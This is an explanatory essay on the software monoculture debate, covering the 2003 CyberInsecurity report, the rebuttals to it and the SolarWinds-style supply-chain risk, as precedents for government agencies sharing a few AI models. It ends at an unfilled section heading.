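# The Software Monoculture Debate and the SolarWinds Compromise as Precedents for Government Use of Shared AI Models

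## Why many users of one product can fail together

Computer-security experts disagree about whether a country is less safe when most of its computers run the same software, a dispute known as the software monoculture debate. In 2003, seven of them published a joint report arguing that it is, using Microsoft Windows as their example. In 2020, attackers tampered with software updates from SolarWinds, an American vendor, and used them to reach many US federal agencies. Both episodes raise the question of what a government risks when many of its agencies depend on one product. Federal agencies now rely on a few AI models, so the same question applies to those models.

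Identical machines are easier to manage, and employees who move to another office have less to relearn, so each agency has a good reason to buy what the others bought. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper about AI in British financial firms, describes the result as a collective vulnerability built out of individually reasonable decisions. If a widely used model fails, every firm that relies on it is affected at the same time, and the same reasoning applies to government agencies.

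### Monocultures, cascades and tampered updates

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw exposes most of them. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the report of an expert workshop for the US Air Force, explains that the term comes from biology, where a single pathogen can exterminate a population that consists of one organism but kills only some members of a varied population. The Air Force was then creating a monoculture by restricting its purchases so that all new desktop computers would run virtually the same operating system and applications. The workshop's definition requires only that most systems run apparently identical components for some service, so an office full of different computers with the same mail program is a monoculture for mail.

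A shared flaw is a weakness present in many systems, so one attack works on all of them. In 2014, for example, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in the popular encryption library OpenSSL. Anyone who could exploit it on one web server could do the same on any other server with the faulty version, but they still had to attack each server separately.

In a cascade failure the attacker is spared that work, because each compromised system attacks the next. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the report of the seven experts, gives the worms Nimda and Slammer as examples. These programs could copy themselves quickly from one Windows machine to another because nearly all the machines had the same vulnerabilities, so an attack that worked on one usually worked on the next. A cascade of this kind also requires the machines to be connected. A worm cannot spread among a thousand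 identical computers that have no link between them, even though they share every flaw.

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches customers through a product or update they trust. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, describes how attackers get into a vendor's network and insert malicious code into its software before the vendor sends it out. Customers then install the software, as they are supposed to. Their machines don't need to share a weakness beforehand, because the update puts the same one into every copy. In 2017, Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread the NotPetya malware through tax accounting software popular there, and it disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare far outside the country.

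An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or a document, into an output, such as an answer or a summary. Most current models learned to do this from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the same one might summarise case files for one agency and write software for another. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make it up and largely determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights can run and study the model without its maker. Some developers let anyone download the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models, while others keep the weights private and sell access.

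Two agencies that use the same version of a model share the same weights and the same flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns for this reason that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, with a fault in one model reaching every application built on it.

### Ten agencies and one product

Suppose ten agencies each use a product that attackers have a 5% chance of compromising in a given year. The amount of trouble the government should expect depends on how many different products the agencies use.

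If ten agencies each use a different product, and each product independently has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that all ten get through the year unharmed is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves a chance of about 40% that attackers compromise at least one. The chance that they compromise all ten is 0.05 to the tenth power, or roughly one in ten trillion, which is too small to plan for.

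If all ten agencies share one product, a successful attack on it compromises all ten, so the chance of at least one loss and the chance of ten losses are both 5%. With two independent products, each used by five agencies, the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and the chance of losing all ten agencies is 0.05², or 0.25%.

| Arrangement | At least one agency hit | Five or more hit | All ten hit | Expected number hit per year |
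|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten products, one agency each | about 40% | about 0.006% | negligible | 0.5 |
| Two products, five agencies each | 9.75% | 9.75% | 0.25% | 0.5 |
| One product, all ten agencies | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |

The expected number of compromised agencies, shown in the last column, is half an agency per year however the government arranges its purchases. On these assumptions, sharing a product does not raise the average loss, but it concentrates the losses in fewer years. With ten products, the government has a compromise about every two and a half years, usually in a single agency. With one product, it has a compromise only once every twenty years on average, but all ten agencies are compromised in the same year.

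If *n* agencies are divided evenly among *k* products, and each product independently has a chance *p* of being compromised in a given year, then the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and the chance that all of them are compromised is *p*^*k*. The expected number of agencies hit is *np*. The variance of that number, which measures how far individual years stray from the average, is *n*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*k*. Using more products therefore leaves the average unchanged but reduces the variance, which is ten times as large with one product as with ten.

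Moving from one product to two cuts the chance that every agency is hit in the same year to a twentieth, but it nearly doubles the chance that at least half of them are. The move is worthwhile for a government that can still work with half its agencies down, and more doubtful for one that cannot.

This difference has long mattered to insurers. *Modeling and pricing cyber insurance* distinguishes idiosyncratic risks, which are independent and average out over a large pool of clients, from systematic risks, which come from vulnerabilities that clients share, for instance because they use the same software. A company insuring the ten agencies could set aside a fairly steady sum each year if they used separate products, but if they all used the same one, the insurer would face either no claims or ten.

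Spare copies of the shared product do not help much either. Geer, who was lead author of the 2003 report, explains why in his essay *A Rubicon*. Redundancy works against wear because random faults seldom strike the original and the spare together, but a deliberate attacker can exploit the same vulnerability in both. To be useful against such an attacker, a spare has to do the same job by a different mechanism.

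### What the example assumes

The arithmetic depends on three assumptions: the products are equally good, so 5% is the right figure for each however many agencies use it; they fail independently; and harm grows in proportion to the number of agencies hit. The disputes over monoculture, in 2003 and since, are largely about whether these assumptions hold. Each can be wrong in ways that count against sharing or in its favour.

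A product used by ten agencies is a richer target than a product used by one, so it is doubtful that the two are equally likely to be compromised. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that attackers go where the reward is greatest, and that enough attempts will get past even a very good defender. An organisation that repels 99.9% of attempts has only a 63% chance of repelling 459 in a row. In the ten-agency example, suppose that attackers aim at the one shared product all the attempts they would otherwise have spread over ten products, and that its defences are no better than those of the separate products. Its yearly chance of compromise then rises from 5% to about 40%, and the expected number of agencies hit each year rises from 0.5 to about 4.

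But a large provider may well have better defences. According to the same paper, large providers can afford more professional security and learn from having more customers, as when an antivirus company with a larger customer base sees new malware sooner. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a small organisation repels 75% of attempts and faces one. It is safer handing its security to a provider that repels 99.9% only if that provider faces no more than 287 attempts over the same period. Whether the shared provider is safer therefore depends on how strongly attackers prefer the larger target and how much better its defences are, both of which are hard to measure.

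Ten products sold under different brand names may not fail independently, because rival vendors may build on the same library or implement the same standard. Schneider counts any successful standard as a kind of monoculture. The more the ten products have in common, the closer the first row of the table comes to the last. Bengio and colleagues raise the same worry about AI models, which may share vulnerabilities even when different companies developed them separately, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

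Diversity can also be the more dangerous choice when breaking into one computer helps an attacker break into others. Computers inside one network tend to trust each other, and the Air Force workshop pointed out that an attacker who faces a varied set of them can pick the weakest and use it to attack the rest. If one compromised agency were enough to open the other nine, the example usually used to argue for diversity would instead favor the shared product, with a 5% chance of losing all ten agencies compared with 40% for ten separate products.

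Geer, Jardine and Leverett cite evidence that incidents involving several organisations cost disproportionately more than incidents confined to one. Limited repair capacity is a likely reason. Technicians can restore one failed system quickly, but when many fail together, most have to wait. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* includes repair capacity in its model and finds that identical software raises the expected loss. An investor's diversification leaves the expected loss unchanged, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. In this model, even an organisation indifferent to risk should want some variety in its software.

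If harm grew with the square of the number of agencies hit, losing ten at once would be a hundred times as bad as losing one. The expected yearly harm in the example would then be about seven times as great with one product as with ten.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of customers compromised. Attackers who come in through a vendor's update often compromise customers indiscriminately, as CISA observes, and then choose a few to pursue. Many customers who installed the tampered update may lose little beyond the cost of checking whether they were pursued.

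### Secrecy, correct operation and service

How harm grows depends a good deal on the kind of harm. The U.S. Code (2011) defines information security as the protection of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a product is compromised or faulty, an agency can lose secrecy (someone reads what they should not), correct operation (the system's data or results are wrong) or service (the system is unavailable when people need it). Correct operation is slightly broader than the legal term "integrity", which concerns improper changes to information, because a system can also give wrong results without interference.

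Loss of secrecy is permanent, and one breach may be enough to expose a secret. If all ten agencies hold a copy of the same secret document, the chance that at least one is compromised matters most, and it is 5% with a shared product and 40% with separate products. If each agency holds different secrets, the losses add up across agencies, so the average loss is a better measure.

An outage, by contrast, is temporary, and another agency can sometimes take over the work in the meantime if its own systems are still running. The danger is that all the agencies stop at once. In 2016 an attack on Dyn, a company that looked up the numerical addresses behind website names, temporarily disrupted the services of some 69 companies, including Netflix and Twitter, although the attackers had targeted only Dyn. In 2017 the WannaCry malware, which exploited a flaw in unpatched versions of Windows, infected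 some 200,000 devices in over a hundred countries in one weekend. Britain's National Health Service was hit particularly badly.

Loss of correct operation is the easiest of these to overlook, especially when agencies share a product. An official who doubts a result can compare it with another agency's, but if both agencies use the same product with the same fault, the two wrong answers will match. This matters particularly for AI models, which can have a systematic bias that no attacker introduced. *The AI Resilience Gap* lists such a bias, along with outages and exploited vulnerabilities, among the failures that would affect every user of a model at once.

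Some defences replace one harm with another. Schneider describes artificial diversity, in which a tool randomly varies the internal layout of each copy of a program so that an attack that works on one copy may fail on another. A failed attack usually crashes the program, causing an outage instead of a theft or alteration of data. An outage is the lesser harm for a database of personnel records, but it may be the greater harm for a system that commanders rely on in combat.

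## The 2003 case that one dominant operating system endangered national security

The idea of artificial diversity predates the dispute over Windows. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) proposed it in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* because manufacturers were selling many identical copies of each design. They granted that uniformity makes programs behave the same way on every machine and makes debugging and maintenance easier. But an attack script that works on one copy will probably work on thousands of others, and they expected the danger to grow with the number of identical machines on the network. The Morris worm of 1988 was a precedent, since researchers noticed afterwards that it could infect only a few types of machine.

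To show that variation could help, Forrest and colleagues tested a defense against the buffer overflow, an attack that feeds a program more input than it has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites the address of the program's next instruction and sends the program to the attacker's code, provided the attacker knows how far that address is from the reserved memory. The researchers altered a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, so that it added 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of memory. This stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program, and two other programs they timed ran about as fast as before. They acknowledged that padding doesn't protect against flaws in a program's own logic, because every working copy has to preserve that logic.

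Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), names Forrest as probably the first to use the word "monoculture" for computers, though it does not appear in the 1997 paper. Paul Strassmann, who had held several posts in the Defense Department, used it the following year. The US government was then suing Microsoft over harm to consumers, and Strassmann (1998), in *Microsoft*, argued that it should also worry about an attack on a country whose computers were nearly all alike. He wrote that no agricultural expert would plant one strain of seed across Kansas, Ohio, Illinois and Iowa, and cited the Irish potato famine as an example of the danger. His longer version for the broadcaster PBS, *the pernicious characteristics of monocultures*, describes the famine of 1845 to 1849 in more detail. Almost half the population depended almost entirely on one or two varieties of potato, and about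 1.1 million people died after a blight arrived. Bruce Schneier, who wrote the 2003 report with six others, used the same example when he revisited the debate in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010).

Strassmann also worried about the network Microsoft used to update its software. In *Depend on Microsoft?*, Strassmann (2004) imagined an attacker rigging one of the company's frequent updates to destroy Microsoft software everywhere. Such a supply-chain compromise would not require the machines to infect each other.

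In 2002 John Quarterman, another of the seven, compared dependence on one vendor's software to cotton farming in the American South. Farmers there had depended on a single strain, which bankers liked because its market was predictable, until an insect, the boll weevil, destroyed much of the crop. Quarterman observed that almost all the recent attacks on the internet had hit two Microsoft programs, the Outlook mail program and the IIS web server. The Code Red worm attacked IIS in 2001, and Nimda followed that September, spreading through five separate vulnerabilities. Slammer came in January 2003 and SoBig in August. The security firm mi2g estimated the damage from SoBig alone at nearly $30 billion, a figure that Geer and colleagues quoted in their report a month later.

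### From growth to cascades

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* appeared on 24 September 2003. Geer later wrote that nothing in the report was new and that it was only the first to put the material all in one place.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" begins by estimating that the total computing power on the internet doubled every ten months, because the number of networked computers was rising by 50% a year and computers were becoming more powerful. (The paper also gives the growth as a factor of 2.7 a year, but doubling every ten months comes to only 2.3.) If attackers control a constant fraction of the machines, their power doubles just as fast. Most of the new machines belonged to ordinary users who knew little about security, while the specialists watched over the core of the network.

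The authors held that an attack threatens a whole society only if it hits something indispensable or spreads by itself. *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (Geer, 2003) develops this division. Some assets are unique and critical, such as the approach radars at Reagan National Airport, the Fedwire system for payments between banks, or the GPS satellites. Their operators know what they have to protect and can do so with layered defences and duplicates, so security depends mostly on how much the authorities will spend. In a cascade failure, each machine matters little and the harm comes from the number affected. Nobody can assign specialists to guard millions of home computers. Geer claimed that every computer-security event of public note had been of one kind or the other, and he saw a variety of platforms as the only answer to cascades.

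The rigged update that Strassmann imagined does not fit this division well. A vendor's update system is a single asset that its owner can guard, but an attacker who breaks into it can reach as many machines as a worm can. Geer's advice for critical assets would apply only if someone had recognised the update system as critical.

Geer also argued that governments had reason to care about worms written by amateurs, because constant amateur attacks hide professionals, who can practise unnoticed. A worm such as Nimda also leaves the same back door, a hidden way in, on every machine it infects, so a professional can later use it to enter all of them.

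Identical spare machines share the flaw that a worm exploits, so Geer and colleagues wanted organisations to use more than one kind of computer and more than one brand of operating system. An attack would then run out of machines to infect. There was little such variety in 2003. Geer and colleagues cite the research firm IDC, which found that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and OneStat.com, which put its worldwide share above 97%. They say Windows was dominant mainly on end users' machines, at the edges of the network.

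### Flaws, patches and lock-in

A monoculture would be dangerous even if the shared product were excellent, because a single flaw could expose every user. Geer and colleagues also argued that Windows had far more flaws than its rivals. They assumed that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code, and that Microsoft's operating systems had four to six times as much code as competing ones. That would make them 16 to 36 times as complex, which the paper gives as 15 to 35. Because complexity creates flaws, they concluded, Microsoft's products must be assumed by default to have 15 to 35 times as many.

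Very little supports this figure. *CyberInsecurity* attributes the code sizes to "consensus estimates" without citing any, and its only footnote at this point links to a *Wired* article, with the comment that Microsoft seems at least aware of the problem. It attributes the square rule to unnamed quality-control experts. If flaws grew in proportion to code size, the ratio would be between four and six. The paper also does not compare its result with the number of flaws actually found in each system.

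The same paragraph of the report contains a calculation error. It gives yearly growth of 220% for the code of Internet Explorer, Microsoft's web browser, and 380% for its complexity. Code that grows by 220% becomes 3.2 times as large, and squaring that to get the complexity gives a rise of more than 900%. The 380% figure is correct only if the code grew *to* 220% of its earlier size.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" presented evidence that customers could not keep up with patches. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by 16 September 2003, more than one a week. Many home users did not understand patches, and operators of critical systems could not risk installing one without testing it, because patching very complex software often introduces a new flaw. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch that would have stopped it had been available for six months.

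Customers stayed with Windows all the same, which *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* attributes to lock-in. Microsoft tied its applications to its operating system through complicated, undocumented interfaces that it could change at will, so a competitor could not easily replace one piece. People who had to exchange documents with Microsoft Office users needed Office themselves, and Office kept them on Windows. The paper describes this as deliberate and cites Apple as evidence that the technology did not require it, since Apple's Safari browser used a standard component that was easy to replace. It also warns that Microsoft might one day justify lock-in as a security measure, for instance with a "trusted" version of Outlook that refused to connect to any mail server but Microsoft's own.

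This makes the risk partly a public matter. An office that buys Windows gets the full benefit of compatibility, but the extra exposure falls on everyone who already runs it. CRN's *Experts* reported that Schneier, at the launch, urged buyers to consider the security implications of buying what everyone else was buying. An individual buyer has little reason to do so, which is why the authors appealed to governments.

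### The 50% cap and the other remedies

Geer and colleagues saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would leave two monopolies and the same uniform machines. They wanted governments to make Microsoft offer its main applications on many platforms. One version of this rule would forbid Microsoft to release Office for Windows until comparable versions for Linux and the Mac were ready. Another would make it document the protocols of Exchange, its mail server, so that others could build substitutes. They also wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them.

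"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" made its most concrete proposal about market share, which was that no operating system should make up more than 50% of the installed base in a government or a critical industry. The paper paired this cap with a requirement for common standards, because without them one half of a government might be unable to read the other half's documents.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* claims that the cap "would moot monoculture risk", which is too strong. In the example of the ten agencies, a 50% cap means that five agencies use each of two products. This makes losing all ten much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of losing at least five.

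*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* did not derive its figure of 50%, and evidence that Geer cited two years later suggests that it may be too high. Sean Gorman of George Mason University had found that security worsens sharply once a single platform reaches 43% of the machines communicating with each other. His finding fits the definition Geer (2004) had given his critics in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, which describes a monoculture as a population past a critical threshold of common vulnerability. If Gorman's threshold is right, a government with two equal platforms would satisfy the 50% cap and still be open to a cascade on either of them. Geer's example of a safe population was the audience at security conferences, where he estimated that about 30% of the laptops were Macs and 35% ran Linux, which leaves about 35% for everything else.

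The cap also applies to a government as a whole, so one department could run Windows on every desktop as long as enough others did not. A worm that got into that department could still exploit the same flaw on all its machines.

### The publisher and the dismissal

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members included Microsoft's competitors Sun and Oracle, published the report. The group had been warning about the security dangers of software monopolies since the antitrust proceedings of the 1990s. In its introduction, it accused Microsoft of making its software complex to shut out competitors illegally, but said the authors had reached their conclusions independently. The group's interest is a reason for caution about the claims against Microsoft, such as the number of flaws and the motive for integration. The argument against uniformity does not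 depend on that interest, since Forrest and colleagues had made it six years earlier without singling out a vendor.

Microsoft spokesman Sean Sundwall told CRN that having one main supplier was not inherently wrong, but that the market leader had a responsibility to provide as secure an environment as possible.

The day after publication, Geer learned that he was no longer chief technology officer of @stake, a security consulting firm whose customers included Microsoft. @stake would not tell the Associated Press whether he had been fired or had resigned, but a person familiar with the matter said executives had fired him by telephone that Thursday morning (Bridis, 2003). The company said it had not approved his work on the report and did not share the report's opinions. Its director of research and development, Chris Wysopal, said Geer had presented his own views as the company's consensus.

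*Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003) gives Geer's account of his dismissal. On Wednesday, the day the report was published, Geer told reporters on a conference call that he was an @stake employee and that the opinions in the report were his own. @stake announced on Thursday that his last day had been Tuesday, and Geer said that the company's statements could not all be true. His dismissal surprised him because he had often said similar things in speeches and interviews while working there.

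Both companies denied that Microsoft had influenced the decision. Geer thought nobody could ever find out whether it had, and remarked that a powerful company may not need to call. An @stake official anonymously told the trade press that the firm had fired Geer out of respect for a client, not because of what he wrote. If that is right, @stake fired him because Microsoft was an important customer, even if nobody at Microsoft asked it to.

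Geer had also asked nine academics to sign the report, and all declined. He said they told him the subject was too hot for people in their position. But Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers he had approached, told Fisher that he had stayed out for other reasons, though he was appalled by the dismissal. Their refusals are therefore weak evidence that experts disagreed with the report, and Geer's account does not establish that the nine agreed with it. eWEEK reported that by the summer of 2004 Geer was chief scientist at Verdasys, another security company, and was defending his thesis in a public debate with Microsoft's chief security strategist.

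### The question in Congress

On 8 October 2003, two weeks after the report came out, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the new Department of Homeland Security's plan for its computer systems. The department had just absorbed all or part of 22 agencies, with about 700 different applications, and most of the hearing concerned how to combine them. The subcommittee's chairman, Adam Putnam, said he understood that 90% of the federal government ran the same operating system, and asked how it could guard against a vulnerability that "wipes out the entire enterprise" (transcript in House Committee on Government Reform, *The IT Roadmap*, 2004).

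Karen Evans, who oversaw information technology across the government for the White House budget office, answered that the remedy was prompt patching. She said timely patches would have prevented every such incident of the past year at the Department of Energy, her previous employer. Steven Cooper, the Homeland Security department's chief information officer, said that about 80% of the desktop environments it had inherited came from a single vendor. He said keeping them had been an easy decision, because changing would have been too expensive and might have disrupted the department's work from its first day. But the department was encouraging a mixture of systems for its most important applications and would probably expand its use of Unix and Linux. He had also told the vendor, which nobody at the hearing named, that it had to improve its product's security.

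Putnam called this a very helpful response. He had just written to the government's purchasing agency to demand more standardisation, and he thought that finding the point where security outweighs the savings from a common vendor was "an art and not a science". Geer later recalled that the House had "grilled" Cooper ten days after publication, which makes the exchange sound more hostile than it was. Geer added that the department still ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software.

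The report may have had more effect on research. According to Geer, the National Science Foundation almost immediately awarded $750,000 to Forrest and to Mike Reiter of Carnegie Mellon University to study the question.

### Geer's calculations of 2005

In his December 2005 article, Geer calculated how small a risk to each user is enough to endanger a large organisation. If each of *y* users independently has a chance *x* of infection over some period, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*, the same formula as for separate products. This chance reaches one half when *x* is 1 − 0.5^(1/*y*). That is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200, for a firm of 5,000 users, and about 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 users.

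Geer then expressed these risks as a number of infected websites. There were about 25 million websites at the time. If 3,400 of them were infected and each of the 5,000 employees visited one of the 25 million at random, there would be a better than even chance that someone brought the infection back. With 100,000 employees, about 175 infected sites would be enough.

The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only the chance that somebody in the firm is infected. Geer treats this as the chance of losing the whole firm because he assumes that an infection spreads to all the other machines. Uniformity matters at this step. Suppose the firm of 5,000 divides its users equally between two platforms, each user still has a risk of 1 in 7,200, and an infection cannot cross between platforms. The chance that somebody is infected is still 50%, but each half of the firm has a 29% chance of going down, and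 the chance of losing the whole firm is about 9%.

Geer's separate estimate in the same article, that attackers controlled about 15% of all desktop computers to some degree, does not follow from his inputs. He used a figure from the security company Symantec that attackers were adding 30,000 computers a day to botnets (networks of hijacked machines). He assumed that a machine stays infected for 100 days before being repaired, and that the world had 200 million PCs. Multiplying 30,000 by 100 gives 3 million infected machines at any time, or 1.5% of the total. His printed formula seems to use 30 × 10⁴ captures a day, or 300,000, which would explain the extra factor of ten.

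Geer himself said that 15% felt high. He supported it by mentioning that colleagues had recently found spyware on 70% of the desktops inside a defence contractor, but one contractor is weak evidence about PCs worldwide. The error does not affect the calculation for the firm of 5,000, which does not use the 15% figure.

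## The rebuttals of 2003 and 2004 and the replies to them

Geer's calculation for a firm of 5,000 users assumes that an infection on one machine spreads to all the others. Marcus Ranum, who had designed some of the earliest commercial firewalls, did not believe real machines were alike enough for that. He answered the seven experts in a 2003 essay. Geer remarked that nearly everyone who defended monoculture quoted the essay, and he quoted it himself when he debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, at the USENIX computing conference in Boston on 30 June 2004.

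### Whether real machines are alike

Ranum wrote that his system was more than Windows. Its security came from a particular combination of default settings, patches, firewall rules, browser settings and antivirus signatures, which differed from the combinations on other people's machines. He would accept the word "monoculture" only if every system ran the same software with the same security policy, antivirus product and patches. He thought system administrators might long for that, but it would never happen. Charney made the same point at the debate, according to Ming Chow's summary in USENIX's *conference reports* (2004).

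Schneier, one of the seven, came to accept much of this. In 2010 he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims, or at most 1%. Many of the others had current antivirus software or were on networks with strict rules. But Storm spread largely through emails that people had to open, so some machines escaped only because their owners ignored the message.

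Geer replied that a population is a monoculture once its common vulnerability passes a threshold, even if its members are not identical. A worm that can use ten different flaws can infect a very mixed set of machines, as long as each has one of the ten. This answers Ranum's definition. But Geer added that people may recognise the threshold only after crossing it, and if so, his claim is hard to test.

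The differences Ranum listed also protect best against attacks that defenders already know about. Antivirus software of this kind recognises a worm only after someone has analysed it, and nobody can install a patch for a flaw the vendor doesn't know about. Geer observed that every worldwide outbreak so far had used a publicly known flaw, and asked where the unknown ones were. After part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked in February 2004, people found flaws in it within a week. Geer inferred that several national laboratories had found them long before, which is plausible, but he had no direct evidence.

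The Witty worm of March 2004 gave him a better example. It appeared less than 48 hours after the flaw it used was disclosed and started from more than a hundred machines at once, so its author had probably known of the flaw earlier. Witty attacked firewall software, so some of the defences that Ranum counted as variety were themselves shared products with shared flaws.

Ranum was in the audience in Boston and, according to one attendee's notes, asked Geer why the critics had picked Microsoft and not the Intel instruction set or the web browser. Geer answered only that the data supported him, but his speech had already dealt with part of the question by distinguishing a standard from the programs that implement it. He did not count TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, as a monoculture. Attackers had exploited flaws in SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, but Geer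 blamed almost everyone's use of the same software to turn its complicated data format into code. Schneier drew the distinction less strictly in 2010. He wrote that anyone who wants to be on the internet has to share its standards, and that separate implementations help but don't protect completely.

In the mailing-list message *Re: MJR on Linux/OSS*, Ranum (2005) still called the idea of a software monoculture ridiculous. He added that the many versions of Linux seemed set to prove how steeply administration costs rise when systems vary.

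### What diversity costs and how much would be enough

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft had made cost his main objection in *Monoculture*, his exchange with Geer in *IEEE Security & Privacy*. He argued that an organisation that standardises on one platform pays less to buy, run and maintain its computers, while one that uses several also has to develop its custom applications separately for each. He compared this to airlines, which do not buy as many types of aircraft as they can to protect themselves against a design defect that grounds one type.

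Charney gave Southwest as an example of such an airline, Krazit (2004) reported in *Usenix*. Southwest flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes. A federal order grounding the 737 would stop the whole airline, but Southwest accepted that risk in return for the savings.

If Southwest has bet wrongly, it bears much of the loss itself, but an organisation with infected computers also harms strangers, because those computers attack other networks. Geer told the audience that some people would always fail to patch, but that organisations on a different platform would at least be safe from attacks on those unpatched products. The comparison also leaves out attackers, who may choose a platform because many people use it, whereas a design defect in a plane is no more likely when many airlines fly it.

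Aucsmith also used the biological analogy against Geer. Organisms differ in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle, through which cells release energy from food. He argued that computers likewise vary in their antivirus software and firewalls but share standard interfaces because this is efficient. Geer said in the debate that organisms protect the genes for the Krebs cycle better than any others, and he expected working infrastructure of this kind to have no unnecessary connections. By that standard a shared component is acceptable if it is small and exceptionally well defended, and few people would have described Windows that way in 2004.

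Geer agreed that diversity was expensive but replied that insecurity cost more, without giving a figure for either. Schneier later wrote that running two systems would not double an organisation's costs, because some of the expertise overlaps, but that the organisation would lose considerable economies of scale.

Charney's more damaging argument was that the money would buy very little. If half the world's computers ran Windows and half ran Linux, an attacker could write a program that worked on both or launch two attacks at once. The attacker might not even need to do either. According to *Monoculture Debate*, a post by the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, Charney pointed out that Slammer caused great disruption although it infected less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet.

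Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, reported his conclusion that operating systems would have to number in the millions. A month earlier, according to USENIX's *Renowned Experts Debate Information Security Risks of an Operating System Monoculture* (2004), he had said hundreds if not thousands. The gap between these numbers suggests that he had not calculated either. Slammer attacked only machines with a particular Microsoft database program, and it reached most of the vulnerable ones within about ten minutes. Its small share of the internet shows how little traffic it takes to clog a network, but not that uniformity was harmless to the people who ran that program.

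Whether two or three platforms are better than one depends on the kind of attack. A reader of Felten's post imagined a market divided equally between Windows, the Mac and Linux, and a worm that infects one of them and uses it to flood the internet with traffic. The attacker has three chances to find a suitable flaw. If each platform has an independent 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 14%. Felten agreed that modest diversity might make floods more likely, but he thought it would help somewhat against attacks that erase hard disks, because those hurt only the machines they reach. A Google employee at the debate had seen the flooding problem himself. His company used several platforms, but an attack from Windows machines could still overwhelm its Unix servers.

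Geer answered the demand for thousands of systems by proposing artificial diversity, such as a different instruction set on every machine, which would not require anyone to write a new operating system. Charney said the solution Geer wanted was 50 to 100 years off. His estimate was too pessimistic about the simpler forms of artificial diversity, since less than three years later Microsoft released a version of Windows that randomised where programs sit in memory.

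Charney, who had prosecuted computer crime for the Justice Department, also argued that uniformity matters little when someone wants to steal or alter data. Spies stay hidden, he said, because they want to keep using what they have found. He recalled how a 75-cent accounting error led investigators to a Soviet espionage ring. Perry Metzger, who co-wrote the 2003 report, objected from the floor that this was not the question. He said everybody knew that diversity would not cure everything, and asked whether Charney really believed that having only Windows machines made anything safer from worms. Charney answered that old, unpatched versions of Windows were bad, and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most.

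### Bad software and scarce experts

The software developer Mike Gunderloy thought the critics had the wrong explanation for the worms. In ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument*, he noted that the Apache web server ran more sites than Microsoft's IIS, and the BIND name server and the sendmail mail program were more common on the internet than anything from Microsoft. Yet nothing like Slammer had struck them. He concluded that Microsoft had written some shoddy software and that many capable attackers disliked the company.

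His comparison shows that a large market share is not enough to cause devastating worms. Share still matters, though, because the harm depends on both how many flaws a product has and how many machines each flaw exposes. Sendmail was also an awkward example, since the Morris worm of 1988 spread partly through a flaw in it.

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research who also opposed diversification, believed that popularity did attract attackers. *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* (Olavsrud, 2003) quoted him as saying that viruses had regularly plagued Macintosh users in the early 1990s, when Apple's market share was above 10%. He added that 16 of the previous year's 29 advisories from CERT, a centre that tracks software flaws, involved Linux or other open-source products. Geer could accept all of this, and he told the same publication that a Linux monoculture "would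 be just as bad".

Gunderloy and Gartenberg both preferred patching. Gunderloy wrote that a potato cannot change once the blight arrives, whereas Microsoft's programmers start working around the clock on a patch when a worm like Slammer spreads. But a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited already existed, and many customers had not installed it. Geer cited data from the security company Qualys on how slowly owners patch their machines. They patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines in each successive fixed interval. If every machine starts out vulnerable, 0.2% are still vulnerable after nine intervals.

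Gunderloy's argument about staff was stronger. Few organisations have enough security experts, and he doubted that any of them could protect eight kinds of web server and five kinds of database better than one of each. Schneier agreed in 2010 that a single operating system configured by experts is far safer than two configured by people who know them less well.

Suppose that an organisation's only platform has a 5% chance of compromise in a year, and that dividing the experts between two platforms raises the chance to 10% for each. If the two fail independently, attackers compromise at least one platform in 19% of years, but both in only 1%. The average loss doubles, but a total loss is less likely than with one platform unless the chance for each exceeds about 22%. An organisation that could not survive a total loss might reasonably accept many more partial losses.

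The shortage of experts is a reason for each organisation to standardise, but it doesn't require them all to choose the same product. If some standardise on Windows and others on Linux, each can concentrate its experts and the country still has some variety. Felten expected a competitive market to produce this variety by itself, because customers would switch to less common products to avoid attacks.

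### Picker's case for isolation

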